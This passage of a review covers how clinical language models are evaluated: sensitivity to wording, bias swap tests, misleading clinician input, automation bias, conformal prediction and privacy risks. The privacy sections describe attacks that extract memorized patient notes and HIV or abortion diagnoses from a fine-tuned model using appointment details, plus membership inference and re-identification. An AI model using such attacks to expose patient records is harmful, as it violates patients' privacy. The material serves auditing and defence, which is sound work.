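Predictions can also change even when the medical information stays the same. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites work by Hager and colleagues in which rephrasing the request changed clinical LLMs' performance by 8% to 50%, and reordering the information changed it by 5% to 18%.

*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) tested how four LLMs scored the risk of hospitalisation for 50 invented patients. Each profile began with 15 features the team considered relevant. The team then added, five at a time, up to 50 facts of little or no medical importance, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate. They also wrote the request in four styles, from a neutral instruction to one that stressed the personal consequences for the patient.

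Some models' scores drifted further from their starting values as more trivia was added. GPT-4o mini drifted under all four prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 under only some, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable drift under most. Panda and colleagues measured the size of each change regardless of its direction, so random variation between runs also counts as drift. The patients were invented, so nobody can say which score was right. Still, real charts are full of irrelevant and repeated text, so a hospital would want to run this kind of test on its own notes.

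*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* distinguishes repeatability, agreement between runs under identical conditions, from reproducibility, agreement when the conditions change in a planned way, such as having a different user. A model's answers can differ even under identical conditions. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, asked four recent models which protective drugs were missing from the treatment of 100 invented kidney patients. They sent each case three times with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, set to 0. Depending on the model, all three answers agreed in 60% to 89% of cases. Yeh and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the way providers batch requests and to small rounding differences in the computation.

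If a hospital phones patients whose predicted risk exceeds 15%, someone whose score varies between 13% and 17% from run to run may be on the call list after one run but not the next. Averaging several runs reduces this problem, but it takes several times as much computation and doesn't correct errors that the model makes every time.

### Swapping race, sex or insurance

ClinicRealm's fairness check compared groups of different patients, who may also have differed in how ill they were. A swap test avoids this problem by comparing a patient with an altered copy. In DeVisE, changing only the stated sex or ethnicity altered up to 23% of a model's predictions. Where the effects were significant, most models predicted longer intensive-care stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for white and Asian patients.

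A figure like 23% needs a comparison before it can count as strong evidence of bias. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence, it changed 14.1%, a difference of about seven questions. They then repeated an earlier study of triage decisions on 100 cases with two Llama models, comparing each edit with a rewording of similar length. Only 5 of 120 tests reached significance. All five involved adding expressive language such as "really" and "very", and none involved gender.

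This doesn't prove that the models treat men and women alike. One hundred cases are too few to detect a small effect, and rewording a clinical text can change its meaning, which makes the comparison too lenient. Counting changed answers also ignores their direction. For example, changing "male" to "female" might flip 70 of 1,000 predictions, 60 from high risk to low and 10 the other way, while rewording flips 35 in each direction. Both edits change 7% of the predictions, but the gender swap takes a net 50 people off the high-risk list. Yang and colleagues did find bias when they measured direction in a non-medical test, where making a biography female lowered the model's odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse".

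A larger study by Omar and colleagues is more convincing because recommendations differed in the same direction across all nine LLMs tested, which random sensitivity to wording would not produce. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they gave the models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 sociodemographic versions with the same clinical facts. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for others, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes.

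Insurance is a harder case because it should not affect how urgently someone needs care but may affect readmission. A patient who can't afford her medicines, for example, may be more likely to return. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test that adds one phrase to an emergency case, such as a statement that the patient has no insurance, and leaves the symptoms and vital signs unchanged. This kind of test can show that a model uses insurance status, but data on real outcomes are needed to tell whether this makes the prediction more accurate. Even if it does, the hospital would have to make sure that it used the score to offer uninsured patients more help rather than less.

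### Changing the evidence

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 LLMs the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, which varied what the models could consult. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement, and choosing one counted as a high-risk error. "Dangerous overconfidence" meant choosing a risky wrong option while giving much the same answer each time the team repeated the question.

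| What the model received | Correct | High-risk error | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Clean evidence plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |

In the sixth condition, the team filled the model's input to its limit with retrieved passages. This took 50% longer than asking the question alone and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 74.0%.

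The clean evidence had a large effect, but its writers knew the correct answer and wrote text to support it. Wind and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound, not as something a hospital could achieve. A forecast could not reach even that bound, because a clinician could write equivalent evidence about a readmission only after learning whether the patient came back, and using it would be temporal leakage. The test also used exam-style questions with one right answer. For both reasons, the result applies only indirectly to predictions from notes.

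The distracting sentence is closer to what happens in a chart, where one outdated line may appear among many accurate ones. It added only about two high-risk errors per 200 questions, though a real chart may contain far more than one misleading sentence.

Wind and colleagues conclude that safety did not track accuracy, but their averages support this only weakly. In every row of the table, 40% to 47% of the wrong answers were high-risk errors, so high-risk errors mostly rose and fell with total errors. The clearest exception is the multi-step search, which gave more correct answers than the single search but also more high-risk errors and more dangerous overconfidence. The difference in high-risk errors was 0.7 percentage points, or one to two questions out of 200.

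The models tended to fail on the same questions. On the 15 most dangerous, between 53% and 97% of the models made a high-risk error when given only the question. A hospital that asked several models and took a vote would therefore not protect a patient whose case misleads most of them.

### When a clinician states an opinion

Clinical notes contain opinions as well as findings, and opinions can steer a model. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models in 21 versions that differed in how much the model reasoned before answering, and ran each case 20 times per condition.

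Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. In a second condition, it also received an expert's reasoning, which included the correct diagnosis. In a third, it received reasoning from a fictional clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed plausible but sometimes harmful next steps. The prompt included an instruction for the model to do its own analysis.

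Expert input raised the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, and all 21 versions improved. Some of this gain must come from copying, since the models' input contained the answer. Misleading input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, with significant drops in 14 versions. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, GPT-5 lost 10.4 without extra reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 with more reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

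The models also repeated harmful suggestions. Clinicians had graded each bad next step by how much harm it could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting. The percentages suggest there may have been only 27 of these steps, so the exact rates are uncertain. Keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs cut the average for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%, but also discarded about a fifth of the expert's helpful steps.

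A simpler remedy was to add a sentence in which the clinician admitted being unsure. Lopez and colleagues tested this on three models, and the added sentence recovered most or all of the lost accuracy while keeping the benefit of expert input. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

Models that resist bad advice can also resist valid corrections. When a clinician argued for a wrong but plausible diagnosis, GPT-4o changed a correct answer 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong and the clinician was right, they accepted the correction in only 26% to 28% of cases.

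These were diagnostic puzzles in which the opinion was separate from the case. For easily swayed models, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's prediction before showing it a doctor's opinion. In a patient's chart, opinions appear throughout the notes, so this would mean removing the assessments first. The same design could test a discharge model directly. Researchers could add "likely home tomorrow" to one copy of a patient's notes and "not ready for home" to another, leave the findings unchanged, and measure how much the prediction changed.

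### When clinicians see wrong advice

A wrong prediction harms a patient only if someone acts on it, so other experiments give clinicians deliberately wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six written cases. Half could consult correct suggestions from GPT-4o, and the other half could consult suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with the correct suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 23 points. Consulting the model was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants did.

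The trial compared bad advice with good advice but had no comparison without advice. Some of the gap may therefore come from the loss of useful help, and the doctors might have missed some of the same diagnoses on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* included physicians who could not see the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they reached the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), compared with 29 of 51 (57%) for physicians who could see it. The difference could be due to chance. Without the comparison group, readers might have attributed all 29 errors to misplaced trust in the AI.

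In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 736 questions alone, then showed them an LLM's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led to 110 corrections, but 23 right answers became wrong. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the model, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, since a doctor who already finds an answer persuasive may judge its sources more favorably.

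*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect, which is worrying because citations and explanations are a common safeguard for model output.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest.

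None of these doctors was deciding whether to discharge a patient. The closest parallel is *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, in which an AI system wrongly labelled some fictional patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, whatever their attitude to AI. A mistaken "low risk of readmission" label could influence staff similarly, and it would be harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, which a doctor can check against the findings. Doctors have nothing to check a 10% risk against until the month is over, and even then one patient's return would not prove the figure wrong.

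Other features of discharge offer some protection against wrong advice. The decision usually involves several people, who have often known the patient for days and can check directly whether he or she can climb stairs. The experiments also included many more errors than a good model would make, so that the effect would be measurable. They are strong evidence that wrong advice can change doctors' minds, but their percentages shouldn't be used to estimate how many discharges would go wrong because of a model.

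A simple precaution is for the doctor to record a judgment before seeing the model's prediction. Lopez and colleagues suggest asking the model first, which keeps the doctor's mistakes from influencing the prediction, but the model's mistakes can still influence the doctor. A hospital can guard against both problems by recording both answers before sharing either.

### Measuring uncertainty

Over-reliance would be less dangerous if a model could flag the predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jang and colleagues found that the confidence percentages that models state are coarse, and that token probabilities become almost useless for identifying errors when the model reasons before answering.

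Repeated sampling means running the same prompt many times and taking disagreement among the answers as a sign of doubt. It measures how stable an answer is, but a stable answer can still be wrong. When the models in the radiology test were given only the question, their average stability score was 94.9 out of 100 for correct answers and 87.8 for high-risk errors. Because these averages are close, a cut-off strict enough to catch most high-risk errors would probably reject many correct answers too.

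Measuring uncertainty about facts in a summary needs a different method, because an otherwise accurate sentence can contain a single wrong word. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, looked for unsupported statements in 100 discharge summaries written by doctors and 100 written by an LLM. On the doctors' summaries, a measure based on how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.48 for two models. Xiao and colleagues instead ran each summary through a model twice, with and without the account of the hospital stay it was based on. If a word is supported, the account should make it more predictable. A classifier trained on differences between the two runs reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. The classifier can't find omissions, and it needs expert-labelled errors for training and access to the model's internal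 values, which many commercial providers don't offer.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers designed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. It works with any model that scores each possible answer.

Suppose a hospital wants sets that contain the true outcome for at least 80% of patients. It takes nine past patients whose outcomes it knows and who played no part in building the model. For each one, it calculates a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A high score means that the outcome surprised the model. In order, the nine scores are:

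0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.85

With n past patients and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score at position k in this list:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60. For a new patient, the set includes every outcome with a score of 0.60 or less, which means every outcome with a probability of at least 40%. If the model gives a woman a 15% chance of readmission, her set contains only "no return". If it gives a man a 45% chance, his set contains both "return" and "no return", so it doesn't predict which will happen.

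The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If any of the ten patients, the nine earlier ones and the new one, could equally well have come last, then the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case her set includes the true outcome. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model gives the answer "don't know" more often.

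The guarantee is an average over patients, so the woman's "no return" doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being right. A set with both outcomes can never be wrong, so all the errors fall on patients who get a single answer, and their error rate can be much higher than 20%. The method can also meet the overall guarantee while doing well for one kind of patient and badly for another.

The guarantee also does not carry over to a new hospital. If the patients there are sicker, or the doctors write differently, the new patients are no longer interchangeable with the old ones and the argument about ranks fails. The new hospital would have to set its own threshold from local patients with known outcomes, and reset it when its patients, its notes or the model changed.

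### Early death in intensive care

Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, applied conformal prediction to predictions that GPT-4o made from clinical notes. They gave the model all the notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for emergency patients with acute kidney failure in MIMIC-III, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on the risk of death in hospital. They queried the model 30 times per patient and calculated nonconformity scores from the token probabilities. In the full group of 4,714 admissions, 19.3% of patients died, but the team removed most of the survivors to make the two outcomes equally common in the test.

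Before the conformal step, GPT-4o answered "yes" for 93% of the patients who died and 87% of those who survived. At the original death rate, only about 20% of its "yes" answers would have been correct, which is hardly better than flagging everyone. The prompt may partly explain this, because GPT-4o had to answer "yes" if the note suggested that the patient was at risk of dying, which is true of most people in intensive care. The survivors it wrongly flagged also had longer notes, on average, than those it correctly cleared. Many of the longer notes contained repeated radiology text, phrases such as "cannot be excluded" and only brief signs of improvement.

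The target for the conformal sets was 90%, and they contained the true outcome for 90.4% of patients. This average hides a large difference, since coverage was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for survivors. The published coverage and set sizes are enough to work out what each group received:

| Set | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| "Death" only | 45.5% | 18.9% |
| "Survival" only | 0.3% | 1.2% |
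| Both | 54.2% | 79.9% |

The method gave both answers for two-thirds of all patients. When it gave a single answer, that answer was wrong for about 29% of patients, despite the 90% target. It almost never confidently predicted survival, even for patients who survived.

The results would be worse on an ordinary ward, because the balanced test contained a much higher share of deaths. If the percentages in the table held at the original death rate of 19.3%, overall coverage would fall to about 85%, below the promised 90%. When the model predicted only "death", it would be right only about 37% of the time. A doctor who took that prediction as 90% certain might discuss stopping treatment with the family of a patient who was more likely to survive than die.

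Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each outcome. This would raise coverage for survivors to the target and make changes in the death rate matter less. It requires enough past patients with each outcome. A 90% target needs at least nine deaths, and a stable threshold needs many more. With a model this weak, it would probably also give more survivors both answers.

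### When a model should decline to predict

When a prediction set contains two outcomes, the natural response is to withhold the prediction. In the intensive-care study, this would have left 67% of the test patients without a prediction, and 29% of the remaining patients would have received a wrong one. Withholding predictions is worthwhile only if the remaining ones are accurate enough to act on, so a hospital needs to know the error rate among patients who receive a prediction as well as how many don't.

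A hospital can also withhold a prediction without using an uncertainty score, for example when the answer changes between runs, the notes contradict each other on an important fact, the patient belongs to a group that the tests left out, or the notes are very short. The patients whose deaths GPT-4o missed had notes of 461 tokens on average, compared with 1,376 for those whose deaths it predicted. A minimum note length would have sent some of the missed patients to a doctor without a false prediction of survival. None of these rules detects errors that a model makes consistently and confidently.

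When the model withholds a prediction, the clinicians responsible for the patient decide as they would have without the software. Staff could easily mistake a blank space on the screen for a low risk, so the display should show that there is no prediction and why.

Follow-up calls need an explicit rule because the nurse who makes them may never have met the patient. If the call list includes only patients the model flagged, it leaves out everyone for whom the model returned no prediction, even though nobody decided that they don't need a call. These patients may well have the most complicated notes. The hospital could phone all of them or have the discharging doctor choose whom to call, but it has to decide this and set aside staff time before the model goes into use.

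## Tests of whether patient records can be exposed

A model that predicts well can still harm patients if it exposes their records. Researchers measure that risk by simulating attacks. They decide what the attacker already knows about a patient, then test how much more the attacker could learn from the model or from the notes used to build it.

### Four routes

A hospital that uses a commercial LLM may send its notes to the vendor's computers, where a breach could expose them. A model trained on notes may also memorize text or facts from them and later reproduce these in its output. In membership inference, an attacker works out from a model's behaviour that a particular patient's record was in its training data. In re-identification, an attacker obtains notes with the names removed and works out who the patients are.

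| Route | What the attacker needs | Does it apply if the system outputs only a risk score? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes sent to an outside service | Access to what the provider receives or stores | Yes, unless the hospital runs the model itself |
| Memorized training text | A model that generates text and was trained on patient notes | Not through the score |
| Membership inference | A candidate record, or much of its content, and the model's confidence | Yes |
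| Re-identification | The de-identified notes and other information about the patients | Yes, if anyone shares the notes; the output makes no difference |

A fine-tuned encoder such as NYUTron outputs a probability, so it cannot reproduce a discharge note through its normal interface. Membership inference remains possible because, according to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), the standard attack needs only the model's confidence in its predictions.

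A general-purpose LLM that a hospital only prompts has not been trained on the hospital's notes, so it can't have memorized them unless the provider later trains on what it receives. But if the provider hosts the model, every note in a prompt is sent outside the hospital. A two-stage pipeline can both memorize notes and send them outside the hospital. Staff may see only a score, but the first stage generates a summary. If the hospital trained that stage on its own notes, anyone who can query it directly can look for memorized text.

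### What a model repeated from its training notes

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of memorization so far. The team, based mainly at Stanford and MIT, further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model, on 378,035 notes with the names left in. The notes came from 26,948 patients of 192 small family practices in 44 US states, and training went through the whole collection three times.

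The team then had the model write notes about particular patients, varying how much the imagined attacker knew. At the lowest level, the attacker had only what an acquaintance might know: age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children. Higher levels added the patient's name and part of the medication list. The attacker next got details of the latest appointment, including the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the provider's name and the practice's location. Billing staff, a family member or anyone who saw an appointment reminder could know these. At the highest levels, the attacker also had a piece of the note.

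Ronaghi and colleagues counted text as memorized if at least 30 tokens in a row matched the patient's own training notes. When the attacker used public details, memorized text made up 4.8% of the average output. When the attacker used appointment details, 95.9% of outputs contained at least one memorized passage. Those outputs included text from an average of 2.81 of the patient's notes, although the attacker knew about only one visit. An attacker with a reminder for a routine check-up could therefore extract text from notes on other appointments.

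They also tested whether the outputs revealed any of six diagnoses whose disclosure can cause serious harm: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV. An LLM judge marked each output, and people checked a sample of its judgments. This test can detect reworded disclosures that text matching would miss, such as a mention of HIV medicines.

| What the attacker knew | Average AUROC, patients in the training data | Lead over matched patients outside it |
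|---|---|---|
| Public details | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| Public details and name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| Public details, name and some medicines | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Appointment details | 0.739 | 0.223 |

Using public details to recover the diagnoses worked about as well as chance. With appointment details, the AUROC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, but only 0.58 for depression.

The last column of the table comes from a control group, which the study needed because a model can name the right diagnosis without having memorized anything. Depression is common, for example, and some diagnoses are more likely at certain ages. For each diagnosis, the team assembled four groups of 100 patients, with and without the diagnosis and in and out of the training data, and matched them on age, sex and number of notes. With public details in the prompt, the model did as well for patients it had never trained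 on, so it was inferring the diagnosis from the prompt. With appointment details, the AUROC for HIV was 0.32 higher for patients in the training data than for those outside it. The AUROC for patients outside was about 0.50, which is no better than chance, so the model's success with patients in the training data came from their records.

The scoring makes the attack look more reliable than it would be in practice, because the AUROCs cover only outputs that mentioned the diagnosis. For abortion and HIV, only about a third of outputs mentioned it, averaged over all levels of attacker knowledge, so an attacker would often not learn whether a patient had the diagnosis.

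The other is that 45.5% of the patients tested for HIV had it, compared with 1% of the patients in the training data. With appointment details, every HIV disclosure in the test was correct. But suppose the model revealed HIV for half of the patients who had it and wrongly indicated it for one in 100 of the rest. In a population where 1% have HIV, only about a third of the disclosures would be true. An attacker targeting a particular person might believe a false disclosure, which could do as much damage as a true one.

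### Template text and the upper bound

Much of what the model repeated was useless to an attacker. With appointment details, 36% of the memorized tokens were template text, such as section headings and standard lists of symptoms the patient did not have. In the section that reviews symptoms by body system, the share was about 87.5%. About 45% of the memorized passages also appeared in other patients' notes, a few of them in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. The 95.9% figure overstates the harm because a single run of template text was enough for an output to count.

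Patient histories and accounts of the current illness consisted mostly of revealing text unique to one patient. Of the passages that were both revealing and unique to a patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Copying old text into new notes, which already makes charts easy to misread, probably also makes sensitive passages easier for models to memorize.

Ronaghi and colleagues describe their patient group as giving an upper bound on the harm from this kind of leak. They trained only on patients with at least one of the six diagnoses, so every record contained something damaging. Many ordinary patients' records would reveal much less. The bound does not apply to how much a model can memorize, and a larger model, or one trained for more rounds, might retain more.

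Removing names before training would probably have reduced the leakage. The team tested the model without the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. That training might stop a model from reproducing notes, or it might make the model more likely to answer questions about a patient. The study shows that this kind of leak can happen, but its percentages come from one model and one set of notes.

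### Why a 2021 study found so little

*Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021) had earlier reported more reassuring results. The study put invented names back into the de-identified MIMIC-III notes, trained BERT models on them, and tried to recover which patient had which condition. Its simple methods extracted very little, and guessing the most common conditions for every patient worked better than querying the model.

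The results differ partly because BERT isn't built to write long passages, while Qwen3.5-9B learns to continue text and is around 80 times the size of a standard BERT. The 2021 researchers warned that their result might not hold for models that generate text. Family practice records also cover years of a patient's care and repeat facts across visits, which gives a model more chances to learn each one.

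But the two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. In the 2021 study, the attacker knew little more than a patient's name. In 2026, when Ronaghi and colleagues gave their much larger model a name and public details, the attack also did barely better than chance. It worked better when they gave the model a combination of details that appeared together at the top of the patient's notes, such as a date of birth and a visit date. Nobody appears to have tested a clinical encoder with the same details. The 2021 result supports releasing an encoder only if the likely attackers are unsophisticated and know little about the patients.

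### Working out who was in the training data

A membership attack produces a yes or no: this record was in the training data, or it wasn't. Models tend to be more confident about text they were trained on, and the attacker looks for that extra confidence. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, measured the resulting leakage as:

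leakage = P(flagged, if in the training data) − P(flagged, if not)

Leakage measures how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in a model's training data, from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a perfect attack. Among language models trained on hospital notes, GPT-2, an early text generator, had the highest leakage, about 7%, when the attacker could inspect its internal values. At that level, if half the candidate records were in the training data, the attacker would be right 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT-style models leaked less than GPT-2, and the smallest one leaked about 2%. Combining everything written about one patient made the attack more effective, and patients with rare diseases may be more exposed.

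Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, got a similar result with a newer model, Llemr, an LLM that answers questions about patients' coded records. Their attack tried to distinguish 10,000 question-and-answer pairs in Llemr's training data from 10,000 others, and its AUROC was 0.54. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs, it correctly flagged 1.46% of the training pairs. Rewording the pairs made no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text.

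These results don't show that every clinical model is safe. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that one attack on a small Llama model identified 2.4% of the training examples from a healthcare dataset and 41.2% of those from a dataset of medical instructions, at a 1% false-positive rate in both cases. A hospital would have to run the attack on its own model, because that model may not resemble Llemr.

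The harm depends on what being in the training data reveals about a patient. If a hospital trained a model on all its patients, a successful attacker learns only that someone was once a patient there. If it trained the model only on psychiatric discharge notes, as Yoon and colleagues did, the attacker learns that the person had a psychiatric admission. But most of these tests assume that the attacker already has the record or something close to it, and an attacker who has a patient's psychiatric notes would already know she was admitted.

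### Identifying patients from notes without names

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets hospitals share or sell patient notes after de-identifying them. Under its Safe Harbor rule, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, addresses, telephone and record numbers, and any date more exact than the year. The last kind covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. Alternatively, a hospital can have an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

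Records without names can still identify a person. Palacios and colleagues cite a researcher who studied hospital discharge data from Washington State. The data listed the hospital, diagnosis and doctor but no names or addresses. Using newspaper reports about 81 named patients, the researcher uniquely matched 35 of them to their records.

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), including some of the researchers behind NYUTron, tested free text. They ran 222,949 notes from 170,283 NYU Langone patients through Philter, a widely used program that removes identifiers. They then fine-tuned a small BERT model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and insurance type, whether the patient's home area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note. The model got sex right more than 99.7% of the time and beat guessing on all six,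 even with only 1,000 training notes.

The imagined attacker looks up everyone in a patient database who fits the predictions and picks one person at random. The chance of success is:

P(identified) = P(patient is in the matching group) × 1 / (size of the group)

If the matching group had 100 members and included the right patient 34% of the time, the chance of identifying that patient would be 0.34%. This was the highest risk Jiang and colleagues found at any trade-off between keeping the group small and including the patient. Guessing the most common value of each fact gave a highest risk of 0.0091%, about 37 times lower.

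Whether 0.34% is a lot depends on the attacker. Jiang and colleagues consider it conservative, because a real attacker could narrow the group using social media, and current models are far more capable than the one they used. But their attacker also had labelled notes from the same hospital to learn from and a complete list of its patients to search, which are unusual advantages. An attacker searching a voter register instead would not see the month in which someone saw a doctor.

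They apply the 0.34% rate to everyone in urban America and estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. Their larger totals like this one are harder to accept because the rate depends on the size of the database. The attack covered about 17,000 patients, and 0.34% of them is 58 people. In a database ten times as large, about ten times as many people would fit each set of predictions, so the chance of picking the right one would fall to about a tenth.

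Jiang and colleagues argue against Safe Harbor because a note describes a person's life, and what remains after redaction is still connected to who and where that person is. In their invented example, a patient is pregnant and loves dressage. Even with her birth date and postcode removed, a reader can infer that she is an adult woman who probably lives somewhere wealthy. The AUROC for predicting a patient's borough was 0.83 from the original notes and 0.78 from the de-identified ones, so redaction removed little of this information. Removing the rest would mean removing the medical content that makes notes worth sharing. They conclude that the law should stop treating notes as either identified or safe.

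This argument is a persuasive criticism of the word "de-identified", but it doesn't show that Safe Harbor achieves nothing. A note with a name on it identifies the patient every time, whereas the attacker in this test failed at least 99.66% of the time. The claim that a diagnosis alone reveals identity is also weakly supported, since diagnosis predicted borough with an AUROC of only 0.59. Some of the remaining signal could come from identifiers the software missed, such as the name of a local clinic. In that case, better redaction would help more than the argument implies.

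### What redaction software and its graders miss

*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) found that such misses are common. The study tested eight LLMs and two purpose-built programs on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found about 96% of the identifiers and had an F1 score of 0.918. Stanford's TiDE, the better of the two programs, found 76% and had an F1 score of 0.779.

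TiDE normally also uses a list of each patient's real names and numbers, which the team withheld so that every system had the same input. On 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, the LLMs' lead was much smaller (0.894 against 0.866), and giving TiDE the list made almost no difference. The lead therefore seems to depend on the kind of note. It was widest for identifiers that only make sense in context, such as pager numbers.

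Even Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers, or about two per note. Of these, 61 were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. A rare childhood cancer, a named specialist centre and a date can together identify a child. When the team named these kinds of local term in the instructions, the model found 48 of the 61. The team wrote the new instructions after studying errors in the same notes, so the gain would probably be smaller on other notes.

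The LLMs also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, which the scoring counted as mistakes. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all 49 to be real identifiers. The team then added the missing terms to the reference annotation for the ten notes with the most disagreement. Against the corrected annotation, Sonnet 4.6 with its original instructions found 84.7% of identifiers, down from 97.2%. The average drop across all notes would be smaller, because these ten had the most disagreement. But if people and software overlook the same local terms, published detection rates for de-identification are too high, and a hospital that relies on them will release more identifiers than it expects.

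### Defences and what they cost

Running the model on the hospital's own computers keeps notes from going to an outside service. It does not prevent memorization or membership inference, which depend on how the model was trained. Local use has also become affordable for some tasks. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, ran a de-identification system built around Google's Gemma 4 on one workstation with a single graphics card. The most thorough version found 98.9% of the identifiers in a set of nursing notes, but only about 54% of its removals were identifiers. A more selective version found 96.5%, and 83% of its removals were identifiers. When asked to check its own findings, the LLM discarded about a quarter of the real identifiers.

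A hospital that wants a stronger commercial model has to rely on a contract. Palacios and colleagues sent their notes to Amazon's cloud under an agreement of the kind HIPAA requires, which barred the provider from keeping the text or training on it. Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, caution that privacy rules may forbid sending notes off-site at all. Even where the rules allow it, a contract can't prevent hackers from stealing the notes. Jiang and colleagues cite Change Healthcare, a US medical claims processor whose patient data hackers leaked in 2024. None of these studies measured how often outside AI services expose notes, so the evidence on this route is much thinner than on the other three.

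De-identifying notes before sharing them or training on them reduces the harm from every route of exposure, but it can also remove medical facts. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) had a physician and a computer scientist review 500 wrong redactions by each tool on each set of notes. On MIMIC-III discharge summaries, 252 of the 500 by Llama 3.3 removed something clinically relevant, such as a medicine or a test result, and physicians rated 195 of those losses as serious. Llama wrongly removed about 25 tokens per summary, so the average summary lost roughly a dozen clinically relevant ones. An older program, Deidentify, did worse, removing clinically relevant text in 444 of its 500. On a set of referral letters, the share of wrong redactions that removed clinically relevant text was much lower, from 3% to 18%.

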